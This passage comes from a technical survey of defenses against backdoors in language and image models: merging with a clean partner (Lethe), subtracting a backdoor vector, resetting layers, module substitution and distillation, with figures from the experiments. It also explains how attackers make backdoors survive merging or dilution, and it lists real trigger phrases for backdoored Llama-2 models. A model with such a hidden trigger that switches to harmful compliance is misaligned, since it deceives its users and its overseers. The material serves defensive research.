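3. Add the LoRA changes to the base weights, so that the clean partner has the same shape as the suspect model.
4. Merge the partner with the suspect model.

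The second part of Lethe changes the prompt but not the weights. A keyword-finding algorithm picks out important words in each input, and Lethe appends their dictionary definitions to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Training the clean partner model with LoRA took less compute than full fine-tuning and worked nearly as well. On Emotion with Llama-2-7B, the complete defense with a LoRA partner left an average attack success rate of 4.2% over two attacks and an average clean accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 3.3% and 88.0% with a fully fine-tuned partner.

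#### Spherical interpolation and the mixing weight

Lethe merges the models by spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. If $\tilde\theta$ are the suspect's weights and $\hat\theta$ the clean partner's, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\tilde\theta + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\hat\theta$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as two long arrows from the origin. The mixing weight $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ the result is the suspect model, at $t=1$ it is the clean partner, and in between it moves along an arc from one to the other. Linear merging follows the straight line instead:

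$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = (1-t)\,\tilde\theta + t\,\hat\theta$$

SLERP and linear merging should give almost the same result for two models fine-tuned from the same base, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and the two weight vectors point in nearly the same direction. If the angle between them were 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, SLERP at $t=0.5$ would multiply each model by 0.5006, where linear merging uses 0.5. At 90 degrees it would use 0.71, but the angle between two fine-tuned copies of Llama-2 is far smaller than that.

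The choice of $t$ matters far more. Merging with one clean partner at mixing weight $t$ leaves about $1-t$ of the backdoor's weight change, the same as averaging $1/(1-t)$ models. In the toy classifier from the last section, half of the change remains at $t=0.5$, and the trigger still flips every review. At $t=0.8$ the trigger lowers the score by 2.4 points and flips one review in five, the same as when averaging five models. But 80% of the merged model's task knowledge then comes from the partner, which was trained on a tenth of the data.

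Chen and colleagues don't give the value of $t$ they used. They say only that they kept the default settings of MergeKit, a merging toolkit, when they compared merge rules. So we can't tell from their results whether halving the backdoor was enough or whether the clean model had most of the weight in the merge.

#### What merging does by itself

Chen and colleagues measured the merge and the definitions separately and together. Only the merge changes the weights, so only the results for the merge alone are relevant to removing a backdoor from the model. In the chat rows, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

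| Model and task | Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, merge only | ASR, definitions only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Emotion | CBA | 100.0% | 12.9% | 98.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT2-XL, Emotion | CBA | 74.9% | 4.7% | 61.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), Emotion | CBA | 100.0% | 1.8% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | CBA | 100.0% | 8.9% | 94.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Emotion | BadEdit | 100.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 5.2% |
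| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | LWP | 73.8% | 2.7% | 70.9% | 4.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | DTBA | 38.0% | 9.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), chat | DTBA | 75.0% | 17.0% | 65.0% | 16.0% |

Most of the reduction in ASR comes from the merge. Definitions alone barely weaken any of these backdoors, and after a merge they usually change the ASR by a point or two in either direction. The exception is the first row, where they lower it from 12.9% to 3.1%, their largest gain in any of the ablations. In that row, the merged model's accuracy on ordinary tweets was 92.8%, slightly above the suspect's 91.3%.

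Chen and colleagues don't report how often a clean model gives the attacker's label on triggered inputs. For CBA on Emotion, the rate is probably a few percent at most, because a 92% accurate model mislabels only 8% of tweets and the attacker's label is one of five possible wrong answers. If so, both parts together brought Llama-2 close to a clean model, but the merge alone left some of the backdoor working.

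The definitions are also imprecise. Chen and colleagues examined 20 failures and found seven in which the algorithm had picked empty words such as "really". In five more, the definition didn't fit the context. For "get", for example, the dictionary supplied the tennis meaning, a return of a shot that seemed impossible to reach.

Some of the low figures for editing attacks are weaker evidence than they appear. ROME left GPT2-XL with 57.9% accuracy on SST-2 and Llama-2 with 68.2%, where guessing gives about 50%. An owner would notice a classifier that bad. Merging raised these to 60.0% and 77.3%, presumably because it diluted the damage from the edit along with the backdoor. CBA is the more informative test because its models kept accuracy above 90%.

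The experiments also leave out the simplest alternative, which is to discard the suspect model and use only the clean partner. Its backdoor ASR would be that of a clean model, and its only disadvantage is that it wasn't trained on the other 90% of the data. Zhang and colleagues ran the equivalent test for BERT and showed that using the suspect model added 13 points of accuracy on SST-2. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate their clean partner is by itself, so we don't know how much Lethe gains from merging the suspect model instead of discarding it.

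### How the merge rule and the data affect Lethe

Chen and colleagues compared four merge rules on Llama-2-7B: linear merging, SLERP, TIES (described in the last section), and passthrough, which copies each layer from one of the two models. The figures below are averages over nine combinations of attack and dataset.

| Merge rule | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
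| Linear | 1.7% | 10.5% (DTBA) | 85.6% |
| SLERP | 4.5% | 17.0% (DTBA) | 87.7% |
| TIES | 8.1% | 36.5% (DTBA) | 83.4% |
| Passthrough | 4.2% | 13.1% (CBA) | 86.8% |

TIES had the worst ASR and clean accuracy, at 22.5% and 52.6% against BadEdit on Emotion. Chen and colleagues blame the step that discards small changes, which may delete useful knowledge.

Linear merging left a lower ASR than SLERP, but its accuracy was two points lower. Chen and colleagues chose SLERP because they said linear merging was unstable across models, though they tested the four rules on only one model. The SLERP results are also identical to those of the complete defense, which includes definitions, in eight of the nine cases. Either all four rules were tested with definitions, or only SLERP was. The two formulas give nearly the same result at the same $t$, so the gap between them probably comes from the settings,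 the definitions or chance.

Chen and colleagues varied the share of clean data used to train the partner model from 5% to 80%. The ASR of both CBA on Emotion and DTBA on chat fell as the share rose. They settled on 10% as a compromise between lowering the ASR and limiting the amount of training.

A user without clean data could generate some. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five hand-picked examples and had it write 1,600 more. With these, the complete defense left an ASR of 6.7% against CBA, compared with 3.1% for real data. Clean accuracy fell to 86.2%, five points below the undefended model and almost seven below the result with real tweets. They call the performance comparable, but a five-point drop is a large loss for a user whose model has no backdoor.

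Chen and colleagues also applied Lethe to Llama-2 models trained only on clean tweets. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 92.7% for a LoRA model and fell from 91.6% to 91.0% for a fully fine-tuned one. This matters because the defender doesn't know whether there is a backdoor to remove. The test covers one narrow task, though, and they don't measure whether merging with a partner trained on tweets harms the model's other abilities.

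Size and age of the model made little difference to the complete defense. Against CBA on Emotion, the results were:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 3.1% | 91.3%, 92.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 100.0% | 5.2% | 93.4%, 92.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0% | 1.7% | 93.9%, 90.7% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may store a backdoor more deeply, but a two-point difference between two models is weak evidence for that. On Llama-2-7B, the definitions accounted for nearly ten points of the reduction, and there is no separate figure for the merge on the other two models.

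### An attacker who expects the merge

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the defender will merge in a clean model. Before delivering the backdoored model, the attacker trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one to try to cancel what the defender adds later. The resulting suspect model for CBA on Emotion still had 92.5% accuracy.

The paper reports two different sets of numbers for this result. In the text, Lethe lowered the ASR from 99.70% to 8.59%. In the table, it lowered the ASR from 100.0% to 15.3%, with clean accuracy at 89.3%. The paper does not explain the difference. Lethe left an ASR of 3.1% against the ordinary attack, so the ASR left by the adaptive attack was about three times as high according to the text and five times as high according to the table. In either case, most triggered tweets no longer got the attacker's label.

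In a second adaptive attack, the attacker works out which definitions Lethe will add and plants the trigger inside them. Against this attack, Lethe left an attack success rate of 13.5% and a clean accuracy of 91.3%.

Neither test covers an attacker who makes the backdoor's weight change larger before release. If the merge keeps $1-t$ of that change, multiplying it by $1/(1-t)$ beforehand would restore it in full, which means doubling it at $t=0.5$. Whether the suspect model would still behave normally needs testing, but clean accuracy stayed level when Pawlak and colleagues amplified a backdoor in CLIP. The long-trained BERT suspect whose backdoor survived a two-model average offers similar evidence. A defender can respond by raising $t$, until the clean model's limited training starts to hurt performance.

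### The backdoor as a direction in weight space

The idea that a backdoor can be turned up or down comes from research on task vectors. A task vector is a list of changes to a model's weights, one per weight. Adding it to a model gives the model a skill, and subtracting it removes the skill. Pawlak and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to $B$, which they call the backdoor vector. Adding $B$ plants the backdoor, and subtracting $B$ should remove the backdoor.

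In this picture, merging moves the suspect model's weights towards those of a clean model, which weakens the backdoor because the clean model doesn't have it. Subtraction would target the backdoor directly and leave the task intact if the defender knew the backdoor's direction. But computing the exact direction requires a clean model trained on the same task, and a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

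Pawlak and colleagues get around this by subtracting the vector of a different, known backdoor that the defender plants, such as one triggered by a white square in the corner of an image. This can work only if the vectors of different backdoors point in similar directions. They measured the similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine between the vectors of a simple fixed-pattern attack and BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, was about 0.50 on CIFAR100 and 0.67 on ImageNet100.

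That much overlap is real but not enough. If two arrows of equal length have cosine $c$, subtracting the best-scaled copy of one from the other leaves a remainder with length

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

times the original. For $c = 0.50$ that is 87% of the backdoor's length, and for $c = 0.67$ it is 74%. The measured effect was correspondingly modest. Each test merged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones:

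| Subtracted vector | ASR, CIFAR100 | ASR, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| White square | 20.7% | 66.8% |
| Another fixed pattern | 16.6% | 65.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. *From Parameters to Feature Space* tested the same defense in a harder setting, a merge of six models for different image tasks, one of them poisoned. Subtraction lowered the ASR from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%. The backdoor's weights probably overlap with those of the ordinary tasks, so a subtraction strong enough to weaken the backdoor also damages the tasks.

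The alternative proposed there, LFPM, goes back to merging with one partner but trains that partner to resist backdoors. The defender has 10,000 ordinary images and no trigger. LFPM first learns a pattern that, when added to an image, shifts the suspect model's internal signals in directions that ordinary classification doesn't use, while a clean pretrained model barely reacts. The pattern stands in for the unknown trigger. LFPM then trains a partner to classify images correctly with the pattern present, and to do so at every point on the line between the suspect model and the partner. The merge is

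$$\theta' = \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta\theta_m + \alpha\,\Delta\theta_{k+1}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, $\Delta\theta_m$ the task vector of the suspect merged model and $\Delta\theta_{k+1}$ that of the partner. This is Lethe's linear merge with $\alpha$ in place of $t$. In the six-task test it brought the ASR from 98.4% down to 0.5%, and average accuracy from 63.6% to 58.7%. Against an attacker who knew the method and tried to entangle the backdoor with ordinary features, it left 2.4%.

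A five-point drop in accuracy is still noticeable, and all of these results come from CLIP models that classify images. Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to large language models. It is also easier to build a stand-in for an image trigger, where a small pattern can shift the whole input, than for a trigger such as a topic or a turn in a conversation.

### Partners that carry an attack of their own

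Defenders who don't train the models they merge must get them from other people, and anyone can upload a model to a public platform. An attacker can upload an accurate model with a hidden backdoor and wait for others to merge it, without having access to the merge or knowing which other models are in it. *BADTV* (2025) gives evidence that task vectors from third parties can carry backdoors, and says that interactions between several vectors may make the risk worse than that of ordinary data poisoning.

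Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive dilution. Pawlak and colleagues strengthened one of the attacks mentioned in the last section that exploit weaknesses in the shared pretrained model. After a merge with nine clean CLIP models, the backdoor kept an ASR of 97.2% on CIFAR100 and nearly 100% on ImageNet100. Subtracting the vector of a known backdoor barely weakened it, and its ASR never fell below 89.2% on CIFAR100 or 99.8% on ImageNet100.

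Fine-mixing and Lethe avoid most of this exposure because the partner is either the official base model or one that the defender trained from it. Both are still vulnerable to a poisoned base model, and Lethe is also vulnerable to poison in the data that the defender assumes is clean. Merging with downloaded partners as a precaution can add a backdoor to a clean model.

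## Replacing layers with random weights or with another model's layers

Merging shrinks a backdoor in every weight at once. A defender can instead discard one part of the suspect model, such as a layer or a single weight matrix, and either replace it with random weights and train those on clean data, or copy in the same part from another model. This removes whatever the backdoor stored in that part but leaves the rest of the backdoor at full strength, so the defender has to choose the right part.

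### Resetting the final classifier

In a classifier, the last layer is the natural part to reset. The layers before it form the feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies the features by its weights $w$ to get a score for each label, $w^T\phi(x)$, so this is where the trigger's features produce the attacker's label. The last layer is also easy to relearn because it is small, with about 5,000 of the 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

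Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, compared four ways of retraining such a network on a clean 2% of the training data. These are averages over four attacks, with 1% or 0.5% of the training data poisoned:

| What the defender does | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Trains only the last layer, without a reset | 90.9% | 94.4% |
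| Trains the whole network, without a reset | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Resets the last layer, then trains the whole network | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Resets and freezes the last layer, then trains only the extractor | 15.1% | 91.8% |

Backdoors from heavier poisoning were much easier to remove. When the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data, retraining only the last layer brought the ASR below 5%. Min and colleagues traced the difference to the model's features, where triggered images formed their own cluster at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with clean images of the attacker's target class at 1%.

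A toy example with three features shows why this matters:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, target class | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, other class | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other class with trigger, heavy poisoning | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Other class with trigger, light poisoning | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A new last layer trained on the clean images learns that feature 1 means the target class and feature 2 means the other class, but it learns nothing about feature 3. Under heavy poisoning, the triggered image gets its correct label as long as the random weight on feature 3 is small. Under light poisoning, the extractor gives the triggered image features like those of the target class. Any last layer that labels the clean images correctly will then also assign the triggered image to the target class, so the extractor has to change.

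Freezing a random last layer forces the extractor to learn new features that suit the arbitrary weights. This lowered accuracy by about three points.

### Pushing the new classifier away from the old one

Feature Shift Tuning, the defense that Min and colleagues propose, resets the last layer and trains the whole network, but penalises the new last layer for resembling the old one:

$$\min_{\theta,\, w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(w^T\phi(\theta; x),\, y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle \qquad \text{with } \lVert w \rVert_2 = \lVert w^{ori} \rVert_2$$

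Here $\theta$ are the extractor's weights, $w^{ori}$ is the suspect model's last layer, and $\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when $w$ and $w^{ori}$ point the same way. If both have length 2 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty term is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −0.8 when they point in opposite directions. The condition on the length is necessary because training could otherwise lower the total without limit by making $w$ longer in the direction opposite to $w^{ori}$.

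Ideally, the defender would push the backdoor's features away from the clean ones, but can't produce the backdoor's features without the trigger. The defender can use the old last layer instead, because its weights show which directions the suspect model used for each label. Moving away from those directions forces the extractor to rearrange its features.

The method worked on three image datasets, including GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each cell gives the average ASR and then clean accuracy:

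| Dataset and network | Suspect model | Reset, then train everything | Reset and freeze last layer | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.8%, 94.1% | 43.9%, 93.4% | 11.8%, 91.5% | 0.5%, 93.1% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 82.1%, 97.4% | 67.0%, 97.3% | 43.9%, 95.2% | 0.4%, 96.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin | 95.4%, 85.2% | 1.9%, 80.4% | 0.0%, 71.5% | 0.2%, 79.7% |

A plain reset was unreliable, with an ASR between 1.9% and 67.0% depending on the dataset. It may have done well on Tiny-ImageNet because that network, a Swin transformer, was pretrained on other images and poisoned only during a short fine-tuning. Feature Shift Tuning was much more consistent. On CIFAR-10 it kept the overall ASR below 2% even with only 50 clean images. It also cut the ASR from 83.0% to 1.4% against an attack designed to hide triggered images among clean ones.

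The choice of layers still mattered. In VGG19, another image network, applying the method to the whole multi-layer classifier removed the backdoor, but applying it only to the classifier's last layer did not.

### Backdoors in the early layers

An attacker can put the backdoor far below the classifier. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) designed the LWP attack, which PURE largely failed to remove when the attacker had the user's data. They had observed that fine-tuning changes the top layers of BERT a lot and the first layers very little. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the last layer's output, so it puts the backdoor mostly in the top layers, where the user's own fine-tuning can erase it.

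LWP calculates the loss at every layer instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big[ \mathcal{L}_P\big(F(\hat{H}^i),\, Y^T\big) + \mathcal{L}_{FT}\big(F(H^i),\, Y\big) \Big]$$

$H^i$ is the classification token's hidden state after layer $i$ for a clean text, and $\hat{H}^i$ is the same for a text with the trigger. One linear classifier $F$ serves all the layers. The first term trains each layer to give the attacker's label $Y^T$ when the trigger is present, and the second trains it to give the correct label $Y$ otherwise. (The paper prints the two hidden states the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

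Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data. They used a high learning rate for sentiment, which usually washes backdoors out, and a more ordinary one for spam detection. In the results below, the attacker had the same dataset as the user:

| Task | ASR, never-poisoned BERT | ASR, BadNets | ASR, RIPPLe | ASR, LWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
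| IMDB (film reviews) | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| Enron (spam) | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Lingspam (spam) | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% |

LWP survived best on three of the four tasks, and on Lingspam all the backdoors survived. When Li and colleagues read out a prediction from each layer of the SST-2 model after fine-tuning, the early layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and its effect faded only in the top few layers.

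They tested fine-tuning, not resets, but the result suggests that resetting the top layers would also fail. A reset would discard the layers where the backdoor was already weakest. The new top layers would learn from clean text which early-layer signals indicate a negative review, and the poisoned early layers produce much the same signals when the input contains the trigger. This is the same mechanism as in the light-poisoning case of the toy example, but lower in the network.

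Resetting the early layers would remove the backdoor at its source, but every later layer depends on them, and they hold general knowledge of the language that the later layers can't supply. The defender also doesn't know how many layers to reset, since researchers disagree about where in the network backdoors are located.

A defender who has the poisoned training data can instead control where the backdoor ends up. *Trap and Replace* (2022) does this for image models. While the network learns to classify, an additional loss trains it to reconstruct the input image. This confines the backdoor to a small subnetwork and leaves the rest largely clean, so the defender can replace only that subnetwork.

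### What a reset would cost a language model

A limited search found no test of layer resetting as a backdoor defense on a text-generating language model, though one may exist. Recent work on such models edits the suspect layers instead of erasing them. *Plato's Form* (2026) uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to characterize backdoors, then uses that characterization to find the affected layers and suppress only the matching components. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tests its own weight edits on Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models against baselines including ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a penalty on abrupt changes between layers, and a method that suppresses components after comparing clean and backdoored models.

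A likely reason is the cost of retraining. Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has roughly 200 million weights, so resetting the last four would discard about 800 million. The Lethe experiments used 1,600 tweets as clean data. Training on those might teach the new layers to sort tweets by emotion, but it couldn't restore what the original layers had learned from a large part of the web. Li and colleagues point out that most users download pretrained models because they can't afford to pretrain their own.

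Replacing even the last layer of a generative model with random weights discards many pretrained weights. In Llama-2, this layer scores each of 32,000 tokens using about 130 million weights learned in pretraining. An image classifier's last layer has a few thousand weights, which are learned from the task.

The closest measurement is from the pretrained Swin network, where resetting the last layer and training on 5% of the original data lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.4%. The reset probably caused only a small part of this loss, since a form of fine-tuning without a reset also ended at 81.3%. But the last layer could be relearned from the task data, and erasing pretrained layers would probably lower accuracy far more.

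### Copying matrices from a partner model

Copied layers are already trained, so the defender can replace early layers as well as late ones. Tong and colleagues call their version Guided Module Substitution. Like merging, it combines a suspect model with a partner of the same architecture, but it takes each weight matrix whole from one model or the other. A matrix copied from the partner contains none of the suspect's backdoor, whereas averaging the two models would leave half of it.

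Every transformer layer has six main weight matrices. Four belong to the attention heads. The query (Q) and key (K) matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, the value matrix (V) determines what information it passes on, and the output matrix (O) combines the results of all the heads. The other two belong to the block of ordinary neurons. F expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and P brings it back to its original size. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and therefore 144 matrices to choose from. The repaired model is

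$$M = S \odot M_p + (1 - S) \odot M_v$$

where $M_p$ is the partner, $M_v$ the suspect, and $S$ a table of ones and zeros with one entry per matrix. A one means that the matrix comes from the partner.

#### The score

The defender needs a way to compare different choices of $S$. Tong and colleagues use

$$(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{asr}(M) + \alpha\,\big(1 - \Delta_{acc}(M)\big)$$

where $\Delta_{asr}$ is the fall in attack success rate compared with the suspect model and $\Delta_{acc}$ is the fall in accuracy. At the default $\alpha = 0.4$, a one-point cut in ASR is worth as much as 1.5 points of accuracy. Suppose that the suspect model has 96% accuracy and an ASR of 100%. The numbers are illustrative:

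| Candidate | Accuracy | ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 96% | 100% | 0.400 |
| Partner in every position | 89% | 7% | 0.930 |
| Mixture A | 92% | 5% | 0.954 |
| Mixture B | 95% | 40% | 0.756 |

Mixture A wins. Mixture B is more accurate, but not by enough to make up for the backdoor it keeps.

#### The search

BERT's 72 matrices already allow $2^{72}$ combinations, so the method searches greedily:

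1. Select every matrix type in every layer, so that the whole model comes from the partner.
2. Try dropping each matrix type from the selection, across all selected layers, and each layer, across all selected types. The dropped matrices come from the suspect again.
3. Score each result and keep the best.
4. Repeat from the new selection. Stop when five rounds in a row haven't improved on the best score so far, or when one matrix type in one layer is left.
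5. Return the model with the highest score from any round.

For example, selecting O, F and P in layers 7 to 9 takes nine matrices from the partner model. The search can't take O in layer 7 and Q in layer 12 without also taking Q in layer 7 and O in layer 12. This restriction leaves at most about 460 models to score for RoBERTa-large, and the whole search took four minutes on one GPU.

### How well substitution worked

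The main tests used RoBERTa-large models with 20% of the SST-2 training data poisoned. The partner model was trained on IMDB film reviews and was 89.1% accurate on SST-2 by itself.

| Attack | ASR, suspect | ASR, partner alone | ASR, after substitution | ASR, never-poisoned model | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 96.0%, 91.6% |
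| InsertSent | 100.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 96.3%, 92.5% |
| LWS | 98.0% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 12.8% | 95.4%, 91.7% |
| HiddenKiller | 96.5% | 13.7% | 10.4% | 16.5% | 95.7%, 91.2% |

The ASR fell below the benign baseline for three of the attacks and to within half a point of it for BadNets, while accuracy dropped by about four points. The partner alone had nearly as low an ASR, though, so the method should be judged by what it adds to using the partner alone. It added two to three points of accuracy on SST-2 and one to three on BERT, where the partner alone had the lower ASR against every attack.

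The gain depends on how well the partner knows the task. These are averages over the same four attacks:

| Dataset | Partner trained on | ASR, partner alone | ASR, after substitution | ASR, never-poisoned model | Clean accuracy: suspect, partner, after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Abusive tweets | 50.1% | 44.1% | 39.8% | 85.1%, 84.4%, 84.6% |
| MNLI | Similar sentence pairs | 19.6% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 89.5%, 84.1%, 86.4% |
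| AG News | BBC news stories | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 95.0%, 70.2%, 91.4% |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from AG News. The partner model alone classified only 70% of the stories correctly. Keeping some of the suspect model's matrices raised accuracy to 91% and added less than two points to the ASR. On OLID, substitution hardly improved on the partner's accuracy, and against HiddenKiller it left an ASR of 64.2%, compared with a baseline of 53.6%, even though Tong and colleagues had lowered $\alpha$ to 0.1 for OLID to favour removing the backdoor.

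Other partners also worked on SST-2, though results varied. A partner trained on Yelp reviews left an ASR of 23.2% against LWS, about ten points above the baseline, but kept 96.8% accuracy against BadNets. On models without a backdoor, the method changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on both SST-2 and AG News.

Tong and colleagues also tested substitution on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using the models to classify SST-2 sentences. In all twelve tests, the ASR after substitution was at most 4.8 points higher than that of a never-poisoned model. Accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.6 points on Llama-2 and Mistral. But the researchers had trained these models with LoRA and swapped only the LoRA weights, leaving the frozen base weights unchanged. They also tested only classification, so it's unclear whether a chatbot would still write well with layers from two models. The attacks in all these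 tests used poisoned training data, so the tests don't show how well the method would work against LWP.

#### A check on whether the backdoor is gone

To test whether substitution had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the repaired SST-2 model on 0.1% of the original poisoned training set, or about 67 sentences. Its ASR rose from 3.8% to 11.9%, while the same training raised a clean model's ASR from 4.1% to 9.5%. The repaired model therefore relearned the backdoor only slightly more readily than the clean model learned it, which suggests that little of the original association was left.

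As with averaging, the partner's backdoor has to differ from the suspect's. A partner with the same attack and the same trigger left the ASR at 100%, while one with a BadNets backdoor and different trigger words reduced it to about 7%.

### The data that substitution needs

The defender can't measure the ASR in the score without the trigger, so Tong and colleagues estimate it from the suspect model's training data, or from a sample of about 1% of it. They draw the clean set at random, so it includes some poisoned examples. They build the poisoned set from the examples on which the suspect model is most confident, because backdoored models tend to be especially confident on poisoned examples.

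The method therefore assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like, but it needs examples that contain the trigger. A company that trained on unverified data and later learned of the problem would have such examples, but someone who downloaded a finished model usually would not.

The guess doesn't have to be perfect, and Tong and colleagues work out how good it needs to be. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the guessed poisoned set that really is poisoned, and $\rho$ the share of the supposedly clean set that is poisoned. The two quantities in the score are then mixtures:

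$$s_{asr} = \lambda\,\text{ASR} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{ACC}, \qquad s_{acc} = \rho\,\text{ASR} + (1-\rho)\,\text{ACC}$$

The score rewards a lower ASR and a higher accuracy only if

$$\alpha\rho < (1-\alpha)\lambda \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha(1-\rho) > (1-\alpha)(1-\lambda)$$

At $\alpha = 0.4$, both hold when $\rho < 1.5\lambda - 0.5$. If half of the guessed set is poisoned, the clean set can be up to 25% poisoned. Picking examples at random from a dataset with 20% poison gives $\lambda = 0.2$, which fails the condition, so Tong and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as tolerating a random guess. With $\rho = 0.2$, about 47% of the guessed examples have to be poisoned, so the confidence rule has to work reasonably well.

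Guessing which examples are poisoned is probably harder when there are fewer of them. Against BadNets, substitution left an ASR of 12.4% when 5% of the data was poisoned, compared with 4.5% at both 10% and 20%. Better guesses also preserve accuracy. In one comparison on SST-2, the usual method gave 93.6% accuracy, while perfect knowledge of which examples were poisoned gave 95.6%, the same as a never-poisoned model. Much of the accuracy loss may therefore come from imperfect guesses rather than from the substitution itself.

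When the guess fails completely, the repaired model is often little better than the partner. With only clean data in both sets, the method returned a model with an ASR of 4.7% and 88.3% accuracy, slightly below the partner's 89.1%. This failure is fairly safe because the search starts from the partner and only gradually brings back the suspect's matrices. But on AG News, when 80% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned, the repaired model kept an ASR of 99.8%, because giving the attacker's label counted as accuracy.

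A defender with no training data might reuse a selection of matrices that worked elsewhere. Tong and colleagues applied the selection they had found for BadNets on SST-2 to the models with other backdoors. The ASR fell from at least 96.5% in all three suspect models to 9.8% for InsertSent, 13.2% for HiddenKiller and 22.3% for LWS. Separate searches gave a much lower ASR for InsertSent (1.9%) and LWS (9.7%).

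## Training a clean student on the suspect model's outputs

Module substitution leaves some of the suspect's own matrices in the repaired model. Distillation can leave none. The defender collects ordinary prompts, has the suspect answer them, trains a second model to give the same answers and then deletes the suspect. The suspect is the teacher here and the second model the student, although distillation can also run the other way, with a clean teacher repairing the suspect itself. The idea is not new. Researchers proposed it against backdoors in image networks in 2020, and by 2021 others had designed backdoors to survive it, according to Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*

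### What the student learns from

The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, or also from the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. One loss covers both. For each token $y_i$ of an answer it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = (1-\lambda)\,\big[-\log p_S(y_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at that position and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term rewards the student for predicting the token that the teacher wrote. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when both models give every token the same probability. At $\lambda = 0$ the student sees only text, and at $\lambda = 1$ it learns only from probabilities.

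The suspect model's output probabilities contain much more information than its sampled text. Suppose that a certain word in a prompt raises the chance that the suspect refuses from almost zero to 1%, and that 50 prompts contain the word. If the suspect answers each prompt once, there is about a 60% chance that none of the answers is a refusal, and a student trained only on the text then learns nothing about the word's effect. A student that matches probabilities learns from the 1% on all 50 prompts.

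The loss compares the student with the suspect model only on the defender's prompts. If the suspect and a never-backdoored model gave identical probabilities on all of those prompts, they would produce identical students, however the suspect responds to its trigger. The student also starts from clean weights, so it has none of the dormant backdoor neurons that can survive fine-tuning. A backdoor can therefore reach the student only if the prompts contain all or part of the trigger, or if planting the backdoor also changed how the suspect answers ordinary prompts.

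### Six backdoored teachers

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this on six backdoored Llama-2 models that other researchers had released. Each complied with harmful requests when it saw its trigger:

- BadNets reacted to the made-up word "BadMagic".
- MTBA had three triggers, and any one of them worked alone.
- CTBA, a version of the composite attack CBA, combined several trigger words in one prompt.
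- Sleeper reacted to "Current year: 2024".
- VPI reacted to OpenAI as a topic.
- RLHF-p reacted to "SUDO", a trigger planted through poisoned human feedback.

De Muri and colleagues distilled each teacher into a clean Llama-2 Chat 7B by training it to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions. They then sent teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had a language model judge the answers.

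| Attack | Teacher: false trigger rate, ASR | Student: false trigger rate, ASR | Student's ASR minus its false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
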